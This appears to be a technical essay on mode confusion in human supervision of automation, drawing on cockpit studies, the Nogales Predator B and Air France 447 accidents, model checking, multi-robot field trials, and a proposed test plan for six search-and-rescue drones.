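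*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, from NASA's technical reports, traces mode problems to three causes: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and failing to predict the next change. An operator who knows that drone 5 is allocating its own tasks may therefore still be surprised when it leaves the flats for the bridge.

### Surprises in the cockpit

The most detailed early evidence comes from Sarter and Woods's *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a study of Boeing 737-300 pilots. The aircraft's flight management system can follow a programmed route and offers at least five ways to change altitude.

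They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower. The pilots' descriptions are more useful than the percentages. In 28 reports, pilots described mode changes that nobody had ordered. Typically, a pilot had set a climb or descent too steep for a safe speed, and the system switched to another mode, which could abruptly change how fast the aircraft climbed or descended.

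Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews in training and saw similar difficulties. Finally, they had 20 pilots, 14 of them experienced on the aircraft, make a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An observer recorded what the pilots did and asked them questions during quiet moments.

One question was how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect it. Only four of the 20 pilots said immediately that they would disconnect it, and one of those was following procedure without knowing the reason. Some of the others could explain how the automatic throttle worked but didn't use this knowledge when they needed it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. When asked how to leave the automatic approach mode, three pilots could name all three ways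 and seven knew none.

The simulator also cut off the radio signal that guides a landing aircraft down. The only change on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking straight at the display. Experienced pilots did much better than the others on only three tasks.

Sarter and Woods blame poor feedback from the displays and gaps in pilots' understanding of the system. *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter's later review of twenty years of research, still lists both among the main causes. But the original study didn't compare the cockpit with a better one, so it is stronger evidence of a problem than of how to fix it.

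### Why changing autonomy levels adds to the risk

People using a simple device such as a word processor make mode errors by acting, for example by typing a command meant for another mode. When a machine can change its own mode, as under machine-initiated or mixed-initiative control, people can also err by doing nothing, because they don't realise they should step in.

The same command can also have different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods cite the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one already selected, which also put the aircraft into "open descent" mode, with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

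Keeping track of modes is harder with several robots. Six drones with four autonomy levels each can be in 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. Each time the operator turns to another drone, they have to recall its level, which may have changed since they last checked.

Delayed status reports make even a well-designed display wrong some of the time. Suppose each drone changes its autonomy level once every five minutes, and a report of the change takes 15 seconds to cross a damaged network. The display then shows the wrong level for any one drone 5% of the time. If the drones change levels independently, the display is wrong about at least one of the six drones 26% of the time. Showing the age of each report would at least help the operator see which levels might be out of date.

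### Two drones and a simpler picture

A small example shows how a reasonable design can mislead an operator. Drones 2 and 5 follow four rules:

1. The operator can set each drone to waypoints or self-allocation.
2. A drone that reaches its last waypoint switches itself to self-allocation, so that it is free for other work.
3. A self-allocating drone with nothing to do hovers.
4. The operator can select a drone and click on a place. Under waypoints, that drone flies there. Under self-allocation, the place joins a shared list, and the nearest free drone takes it.

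The operator has a simpler mental model, in which a drone stays in the mode the operator chose, it hovers when it runs out of waypoints, and a click sends the selected drone.

| Step | What happens | Drone 2's mode | Drone 5's mode | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator sets both drones to waypoints and gives each a route | Waypoints | Waypoints | Both on waypoints |
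| 2 | Drone 2 reaches its last waypoint | Self-allocation | Waypoints | Both on waypoints |
| 3 | Drone 5 reaches its last waypoint | Self-allocation | Self-allocation | Both on waypoints |
| 4 | The operator selects drone 2 and clicks on the chapel | Self-allocation | Self-allocation | Drone 2 will go to the chapel |

Drone 5 was nearer to the chapel, so it went and drone 2 stayed where it was. The operator had been wrong about drone 2's mode since step 2, but nothing looked wrong because a drone that has finished its route hovers in either mode. Two steps later, the operator was surprised and might well have thought that drone 2 was broken.

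### Finding the step automatically

With two drones and two modes, a designer can find this step by hand. For larger systems, Rushby proposed using a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified machine (*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, 2002).

The designer describes both the machine and the operator's picture of it as lists of states and the events that change them, and writes a condition that should always hold, such as "the believed mode is the real mode". The program starts from the initial state, tries every possible event, and repeats this from each new state. If a state breaks the condition, the program prints the events that led there. For the two drones, it would print steps 1 and 2.

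That condition is stricter than necessary, because an operator can safely ignore some differences between modes. A designer could instead require that a click always send the drone that the operator expects. The program would then print the sequence up to the click on the chapel.

Rushby tried the method on a surprise from a NASA simulator study of airline crews. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude and armed "altitude capture", which makes the autopilot stop the climb there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. That cancelled the levelling-off mode, leaving the autopilot with no altitude to stop at. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet and said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft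 levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby modelled the pilot as believing that altitude capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The program checked whether capture was on in the pilot's mental model exactly when the real capture was armed or the autopilot was levelling off. In 0.24 seconds it found a sequence that broke this condition, the same one that had surprised the captain: arm the capture, approach the altitude, then select a rate of climb.

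Repairing the design took several attempts. Two earlier researchers had suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Under Rushby's version of this change, a pilot who paused the climb by selecting "altitude hold" would unknowingly cancel the capture. Rushby removed that fault, but the program then found that pressing the capture button again during levelling-off would disarm the capture, even though the aircraft would still level off. Making the autopilot ignore the button at that stage removed the last conflict.

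The method can also test a display. Rushby modeled a pilot who sometimes misremembered whether the capture was armed, and added a light that showed whether it was. No action led to a surprise if the pilot looked at the light before every action, but this doesn't show that real pilots would do so.

A designer has to guess the operator's picture of the machine, and the program can't detect whether an operator is too busy to follow it. Rushby also didn't know whether the simplified autopilot matched the real one. Finding no conflict therefore shows only that one assumed picture fits one simplified machine. A conflict is more informative because the designer can try the sequence that led to it on the real system.

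The number of combinations is less of an obstacle. Six drones with four levels each, plus the operator's belief about each drone, give 4¹², or about 17 million, combinations, and Rushby reports that model checkers routinely handle tens of millions. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined model checking with simulation to find surprises early in design. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied model checking to a system for drivers and found 52 mode changes that broke at least one of their rules for telling the driver what the system was doing.

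### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched consoles. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

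| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The lever on the camera console was usually in the middle. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives this sequence:

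1. The first console froze. A log listed 16 such lockups in the previous four and a half months.
2. The pilot moved to the second console without using the checklist, which says to match the levers first. The pilot later told investigators that he had been in a hurry.
3. Control passed to the second console at 3:32:57 a.m. Its lever was still in the middle, so the fuel valve closed. An engine warning appeared four seconds later.
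4. The pilot saw the drone losing altitude but didn't know why. According to a technician, the pilot thought that the second console had frozen too.
5. They cut the radio link, so that the drone would follow its routine for a lost link, climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set course.
6. Without an engine, the drone could not climb. It sank out of radio range, and nobody could regain contact.

The transfer had changed the function of a lever that nobody had touched. The pilot then misdiagnosed the result, and little on the displays showed him his mistake. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the second console's main screen wasn't showing engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need them. Every fault also sounded the same tone, which the technician heard but attributed to the loss of a satellite link. As with MCAS, no warning identified the cause. The NTSB thought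 the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been there. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training records listed no specific instruction in switching consoles. Inexperience isn't the whole explanation, though. In 2004, the engine of a very similar drone flown by the US Coast Guard also stopped after its operators switched positions, but that crew restarted it.

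### Air France Flight 447

A machine can also hand over control because it has lost the information it needs. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French investigators, quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings stopped agreeing. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed from normal to alternate law.

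The two copilots were therefore given manual control and lost some of the aircraft's protections at the same moment. They had requested neither change and had no reliable speed readings. According to the investigators' report, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot flying moved the stick almost fully from side to side and raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds. The investigators attributed the excessive movements to startle and shock at the disconnection.

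Mode confusion is at best part of the explanation. Eleven seconds after the trouble began, the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law and its protections, so the crew had read the new mode from the display. The pilots' website Code7700 suggests that pilots who learn that the aircraft can't stall in normal law, and do all their flying in it, may still think so in alternate law. This is a pilot's commentary rather than an official finding, but it resembles the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods described.

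Similarly, if drone 5 hands over control because dust has blinded its sensors, the label "remote steering" would be correct, but the operator would also need to know which sensors still work and that the drone will no longer avoid walls.

### What experiments with robot teams show

Lewis and Sycara, in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, review several experiments at the University of Pittsburgh. People used teams of robots to search simulated buildings and marked each victim on a map. The researchers treated accurate marks as a sign of awareness, because to place one a person has to work out where the robot is, which way it faces and where its camera points.

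In the first experiment, 45 people worked with 4, 8 and 12 robots. A third did the whole task, a third only explored, and a third only looked for victims while the robots followed recorded paths. Those who only looked for victims found more victims and located them more accurately than those who did the whole task. Having one fewer job could explain both results.

In the second experiment, 60 pairs each directed 24 robots. Half the pairs planned the robots' paths by hand, and half left this to software. Pairs with automatic planning found more victims, marked them more accurately and took less time to mark a victim after it appeared on camera. But they took longer to mark a victim once they had selected the robot. Lewis and Sycara infer that people who planned paths by hand knew better where each robot was and which way it faced.

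In one experiment, some people searched for victims using live video, while others used panoramas that the robots took at chosen points and that they could study at any time. With four robots, the panorama group marked fewer victims within 2 metres of their true position. In a follow-up with 4, 8 and 12 robots, the two groups did about equally well by that standard, but the panorama group did worse when marks had to be within 1.5 metres. This may reflect lower awareness, but people with live video could also drive closer to a victim and judge the distance better.

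These experiments measured awareness of places, not modes. Nobody asked participants what a robot would do next, and the type of automation stayed the same throughout a trial. The results do suggest that automation shifts where people look, since those who no longer planned paths seem to have watched the camera pictures more and the map less. They might miss a mode label on the map, so designers should consider putting it beside each drone's picture as well.

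### How good the remedies are

Researchers have proposed many remedies for mode confusion but have rarely tested them with people who supervise several robots. Most of the evidence comes from accidents, aircraft cockpits and experiments on related questions.

Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes. This removes opportunities for error without relying on anyone's attention, but they didn't test the recommendation, and fewer modes can make robots less capable. Without the automatic switch in the two-drone example, both drones would wait for orders, and idle robots were a real problem in Hardin and Goodrich's search. A better change would keep the switch but make a click always send the selected drone. Designers would then have to check whether the new rule causes new surprises, as Rushby's repairs show.

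Notifying operators of a change has somewhat better support, since alerts helped people notice a stopped robot in the maze experiment by Goodrich and colleagues. The pilots who overlooked the vanished symbols show that people can miss a change when nothing new appears to signal it. Mavridou and colleagues note that NASA's standard for human-system design includes notification of mode changes as a type of requirement, and Directive 3000.09 requires clear feedback on a weapon's status, but neither is evidence that operators take in the information.

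If each of six drones changed autonomy level every five minutes, the operators would receive 72 notices an hour. Operators could easily start ignoring the notices, especially if they all made the same sound, as at Nogales. The software could sound an alarm only for changes that no operator ordered and that alter the effect of the next command. When there is time, advance notice is better still, because an operator can object before the change happens.

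Asking for confirmation has the most direct experimental support. In the US Army experiment, aviators understood the situation better after voluntary handovers than after forced ones. But Sarter and Woods warn that requiring everyone to agree to every input would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. Confirmation also can't help when the automation fails. On Flight 447, for example, the autopilot could not have stayed on until the pilots agreed to its disconnection.

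Sarter and Woods also suggest showing what the automation has done and what it will do next. On the drone display, a line from drone 2 to its next task, or the words "free for any task", would have shown the operator the change at step 2. The idea is plausible but largely untested. Fuller explanations added to the Army aviators' workload, so showing only a destination and a mode may be enough. A forecast can also be wrong, because another drone's failure may change the plan.

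After the Nogales crash, designers proposed blocking a transfer between consoles when their levers were in different positions. This would have prevented that error, but the NTSB could not establish how well the change worked because it had not received the design details. A block could also keep the pilot from switching to the second console when the first is failing and the switch is urgent.

Another solution would be a safe default in which the engine keeps its last setting after a transfer until the pilot moves the new lever to match it. A drone could likewise ignore the position of a new operator's controls until the operator moves them.

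What the drone should do in the meantime depends on why control changed hands. If one operator hands drone 5 to the other at the end of a shift, it can continue its route. If an operator takes over because the drone is heading for a crane, it should stop and hover. The default must also suit the drone's condition. The Predator's lost-link routine was useless without a working engine, though it was otherwise a sensible default.

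## Testing whether a scheme helps

A default that seems sensible, such as hovering after a handover, may still harm a mission more than it helps. The same is true of every limit, trigger and veto, so designers need to test the whole scheme against simpler ones before anyone relies on it.

### What to compare it with

| Comparison | Wrong conclusion if testers leave it out |
|---|---|
| Robots alone | The operators help, when the robots would have done better without them |
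| People alone, with no planner or self-direction | The automation helps, when the operators could have done as well without it |
| A fixed autonomy level | Changing levels helps, when one good level would have done as well |
| Operator-only delegation | The machine's initiative helps, when the gain came from letting operators change levels |

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone. In one experiment, software spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and people using the software managed 69%. Comparing the combination only with people alone would have hidden the fact that the software did better by itself. Most of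 these experiments had a person make a choice after seeing a program's advice, which isn't much like supervising six drones. But in a simulation with ten fire engines, the engines also did better on their own than with some of their commanders.

Comparing a mixed scheme with people working alone can show that people do better without the automation. In the swarm experiment by Nam and colleagues, the mixed scheme beat the automatic one, but the manual runs showed that people did better still by themselves. The comparison also needs to use the full number of robots. *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026) compared software with a person who drove by watching the cameras. With one robot, the software took 5.1% longer on average than the person. With several, the researchers found the job too demanding for one person.

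Comparing a scheme with a fixed level of autonomy is fair only if that level performs well, so testers should choose it from pilot runs. Remote steering is often too weak a baseline. In the physical-robot experiment by Chiou and colleagues, shared switching was slightly faster on average than remote steering, which could have been mistaken for a benefit of letting the software initiate switches. But operators who did all the switching themselves were faster still.

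### What to measure

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mission result | Survivors found, when, and how many appeared on camera unreported | A team that sees more can find more and also miss more |
| Utilization | Time spent on tasks, from a log of commands | Operators can be busy undoing the software's work |
| Reported workload | A questionnaire after each mission | Answers also reflect how stressful the day was |
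| Awareness | Answers to surprise questions about each drone's mode and next move | Questions about position don't test knowledge of modes |
| Recovery time | Minutes from a fault until the drone or a replacement does useful work | Timing from the first alarm leaves out faults that went unnoticed |
| Switches of level | Who started each one, the time it cost, and whether someone soon reversed it | A low count may mean that operators forgot they could switch |
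| Rule-breaking errors | Every breach, such as entering the hospital's airspace | In a combined score, extra finds can cancel out a breach |

The Pittsburgh work on teams of 24 robots shows why the first row includes missed survivors. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien analysed 30 pairs of operators. Pairs with automatic path planning found 15.9 victims on average, compared with 12.3 for the others, but victims also passed out of their camera view unmarked about 70 times per session, compared with 43. Both groups found nearly the same number of victims per square metre, so the gain came from covering more ground. In an earthquake, a missed survivor could be worse than an unsearched room, because rescuers may treat the building as cleared.

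Field teams have trouble measuring workload. In *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators*, Richter, Oberacker and colleagues (2026) explain that they decided against questionnaires in their own trial because field tests are already stressful and exhausting, especially for an operator who helped build the robots. They estimated the operator's busy time from video instead, which worked but gave noisy figures. They recommend that the software log every steering command, task order and change of autonomy level, so that testers can calculate utilization, idle time and switching overhead from that log.

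### Why averages hide the failure that matters

Testers should report the worst missions alongside the average and explain what went wrong in each. For example, a new scheme might save two minutes in each of 19 missions but lose half an hour in the twentieth because an operator mistakes a drone's mode. The scheme would still save 24 seconds per mission on average, even though the half-hour delay could result in a death.

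A short test may not include a bad mission at all. If a failure doesn't occur in n missions, its true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. That is 22% after 12 clean missions. Getting it down to 1% takes about 300.

Few teams can run 300 missions with trained crews, so testers have to cause failures deliberately. The chance of a disaster is the chance that the fault occurs multiplied by the chance that the team mishandles it. If fleet records show that a drone loses its radio link in one mission out of 20, and crews mishandle 10% of the link losses that testers inject, one mission in 200 will go wrong this way. This estimate covers only faults that the testers thought of.

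### Robots with and without an operator in Brisbane

The best field comparison of robots working alone and robots working with an operator is *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), by Robinson, Williams and colleagues from one of the leading teams in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. They reviewed four hour-long cave runs, then ran 12 controlled 30-minute missions at a test site in Brisbane, Australia.

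Each mission used three or four robots, a mix of tracked vehicles and four-legged walkers. The robots searched for 16 objects, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin representing a survivor. The researchers built three courses with ramps, rocks, narrow gaps and dead ends. Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, completed every course once with full control and once as observers.

| Result over six missions each | With an operator | Robots alone |
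|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to the first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a robot's detection to the operator's first look | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from that look to scoring the find | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety incidents | 2 | 3 |

The operators spent only about two minutes of each mission steering by hand. Most of the time, they assigned tasks or marked areas to search first, and the robots otherwise ran autonomously. They rated the work as significantly more demanding than observing.

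The operators' help mattered most at a few difficult places. On the second course, an added obstacle narrowed a passage and cut the unaided robots off from the ground beyond it. The operator who watched that run said that steering a robot past a chair, or giving it a couple of waypoints, would probably have been enough. On the third course, aided and unaided teams covered about the same ground, and in one pair of runs the unaided robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner. The average gain of 1.5 objects per mission therefore doesn't describe either an easy course or a blocked passage very well.

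The detectors gave so many false alarms that a person had to confirm every find, even in the observed missions, so those missions were not strictly "robots alone". The operator in those missions also could not correct a wrong label or position, even when the pictures would have allowed it. Part of the nine-object gap may therefore come from people reading pictures better, rather than from directing robots better.

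The operator's run always came first, so operators already knew the course when they confirmed the unaided robots' finds. This may partly explain the faster reviews, although operators also had fewer other tasks while observing. Both operators said they trusted the robots more after watching them, and one concluded that it was best to "just leave them be" unless there was a clear reason to intervene. They may therefore have intervened less in their later runs than in their first.

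Five safety incidents are too few to show which arrangement was safer. Robinson and colleagues also expected operators to speed up recovery from errors, and concluded that they did, but gave no recovery times. The trials are good evidence that expert operators can rescue a capable robot team from particular obstacles. They don't show how less experienced operators would do, or which scheme for sharing control works best.

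### MOSAIC and its three levels of control

The quarry trial of MOSAIC by Oberacker and colleagues tested a scheme for sharing control in more detail, but without a comparison. MOSAIC represents each objective as a point on a shared map, such as a place to explore or a rock to measure. Its operator can step in at three levels:

- At mission level, robots choose points for themselves, and the operator adds, removes or prioritises points for the whole team.
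- At task level, the operator sends one robot to a place or starts a stored behaviour, such as digging a small trench.
- At driver level, the operator controls one robot's movements directly, although obstacle protection may stay on.

Each robot chooses a point by scoring its own suitability and subtracting penalties for distance and battery use. It does not take the point if another robot has registered a higher score.

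Robots pause for input when they need a precise measurement. A robot that reaches a rock pauses its mission and sends back a picture. A scientist at a second workstation picks the exact spot to measure, and the operator adjusts the arm's target position so the arm can reach the spot. The robot then takes the measurement. The other robots can carry on in the meantime.

The full team had three scouts, all walking robots, and two measuring robots, one walking and one wheeled. Water damage had already disabled one scout, so four robots took part in the final 40-minute mission. They mapped 758 square metres, and the team identified 18 of 32 targets. The robots completed 14 of 17 measurement tasks, which is the paper's headline success rate of 82.3%. That rate excludes exploration tasks.

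The "autonomy ratio" was 86%, yet the robots were unproductive for 52% of the mission. These figures can both be high because time spent planning counts towards each. A robot that spent the whole mission choosing its next point would score 100% for autonomy and achieve nothing. A logging fault also inflated the unproductive share by recording the wheeled robot as planning for 80.8% of the mission, although it was working for much of that time. Without that robot, the unproductive share falls to 37.8%.

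Each robot needed unplanned remote steering for an average of 8.45% of the mission, but one robot needed almost none and another about twice the average. The operator spent 31.4% of the mission on remote steering and another 19.5% on troubleshooting. Oberacker and colleagues recommend adding a person who only steers, and a managed queue so that the main operator doesn't have to work out which task is most urgent.

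The trial shows that one operator can keep a mixed team working through real faults. It can't show whether three levels are better than one or two, because it had only one final mission and didn't compare the scheme with another.

### How much practice operators need

People improve as they repeat a task, and testers can easily mistake that improvement for a benefit of the scheme. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) measured the improvement in 20 people who drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. All of them could switch between remote steering and autonomous driving, and for ten of them the software could switch too.

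Each participant first trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit without a collision. Each then repeated the same mission five times. At random moments, the robot's sensor became noisy or the participant had to compare pictures of rotated objects.

| Average driving time | First run | Fifth run | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-only switching | 290.8 seconds | 280.1 seconds | 273 seconds |
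| Switching by both | 291.5 seconds | 281.6 seconds | 272 seconds |

Practice saved about ten seconds, but the two schemes never differed by more than 1.5 seconds in these runs. A researcher who tested one scheme first and the other last could have wrongly reported that one was clearly better. According to the study, practice partly explained the advantage of shared switching in the earlier simulation by Chiou and colleagues.

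The participants were still slower than the expert after about 75 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how much training is enough. The expert was also one of the experimenters and drove only once under each scheme, so 272 seconds is a rough target. The paper recommends tracking performance during training until it stops improving. It also recommends testing no more than three schemes on the same people, in varied orders, because people keep improving or get bored.

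Recent studies handle practice in different ways. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) tested its three assisted schemes in all six possible orders, but always after manual control, so practice could explain part of any gain over manual control. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) avoided this problem by giving each scheme to a separate group, but each group had only ten people, so a few skilled participants could skew the result.

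Unequal training causes a similar problem. In *HORUS* (2025), people with a map-based interface finished a two-robot search sooner than people who could only steer, but they had also trained for about 20 minutes, compared with seven for the other group. The more complex interface may reasonably require longer training, but the time saved could come from either the interface or the extra training.

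### What volunteers, short runs and simulators leave out

Student volunteers may intervene at different times from professionals. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a robot exploring tunnels until it got stuck. Each person could intervene once per tunnel. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. A scheme tuned on novices may therefore offer help too soon for experts. Testing with experts introduces a different bias. The Brisbane operators, for example, knew their robots and the test site unusually well.

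Choosing participants after the experiment adds to the problem, as with the nine cooperative planners in the MIT study. Short runs leave out fatigue, boredom and shift changes. In Hart's four-hour missions, attention declined slowly, an effect that a 25-minute session would miss. Even short sessions can have order effects, as the Southampton experiment showed.

Simulators leave out faults that nobody programmed. In the quarry, such faults included water damage, wet ground that spoiled measurements, a network problem and the wheeled robot's false log. Experiment participants also usually know that something will go wrong. In the practice study, drivers expected the sensor noise but didn't know when it would start. Real consequences may matter too. One Brisbane operator said that trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood and made him want to intervene more.

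### A test plan for the six drones

A plan for the earthquake team could use the following conditions. The numbers are a starting point for a team with a modest budget.

| Condition | How it works | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Robots alone | The drones allocate their own tasks, and a referee only confirms sightings | No crew, 24 missions |
| People alone | Operators assign every task and set every waypoint | 6 separate crews, 12 missions |
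| Fixed level | All drones stay on region scanning | 12 main crews, 24 missions |
| Operator-only delegation | Operators may change levels and call plays | The same 12 crews, 24 missions |
| Mixed initiative | The drones and planner may also change levels and propose plans | The same 12 crews, 24 missions |

Each crew is a pair of working drone operators from emergency services. Testing pairs, as Adekoya and colleagues did, includes the time operators spend coordinating with each other. The main crews use only three schemes, following the advice from the practice study. The same referee judges sightings in every condition, so that better picture reading doesn't count as better control.

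**Training and order of runs.** The main crews practise all three schemes for equal time. A crew starts the scored missions once its last three practice results under each scheme differ by less than 5% and it can name every drone's mode when the display freezes. Each crew then uses one scheme per day for three days, and two crews follow each of the six possible orders. Each day has one warm-up and two scored missions of 45 minutes. Six simulated towns rotate between the schemes, so that no crew sees a town twice and every scheme gets each town equally often.

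**Failures.** One scored mission each day contains two injected failures. Half the crews fly that mission first, and the testers don't say which one it is. Every scheme gets each of these failures six times:

1. Drone 4 stops working while it scans the flats.
2. Drone 2's status reports start arriving three minutes late.
3. Drone 3's position sensor drifts, and the drone refuses safe commands near the hospital.
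4. Three drones ask for help within ten seconds while an operator is steering drone 5.

The testers trigger each failure at a set point in the mission, such as when drone 4 has scanned half the flats. They record when somebody notices, when somebody acts and when useful work resumes.

Before the first mission, the testers write down the criteria for success. They might adopt mixed initiative only if crews find more survivors with it than under every other condition, recover from failures at least as fast as under delegation, and break no more safety rules. With 12 crews, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting an average within-crew difference between two schemes of 0.9 standard deviations of those differences, but it would miss many smaller gains. Even if 24 missions passed without a safety breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as 12%.

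The next stage tests the best scheme and its closest rival with real drones at a training site, including at least one six-hour shift for each scheme. Without this stage, the test would provide little evidence about fatigue or hardware faults.

A safety officer ends any real flight that endangers people. If two crews break the same safety rule for the same reason, the testers suspend that scheme, repair it, and restart its missions from zero, because the earlier results came from the unrepaired version.

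The testers compare the simulated results only twice, after six crews and after 12. They stop early for success only if the first comparison gives a p-value below 0.005. Otherwise, they require one below 0.048 at the end. Using the usual 0.05 threshold both times would raise the chance of a false success from 5% to about 8%, and checking after every crew would raise it further.
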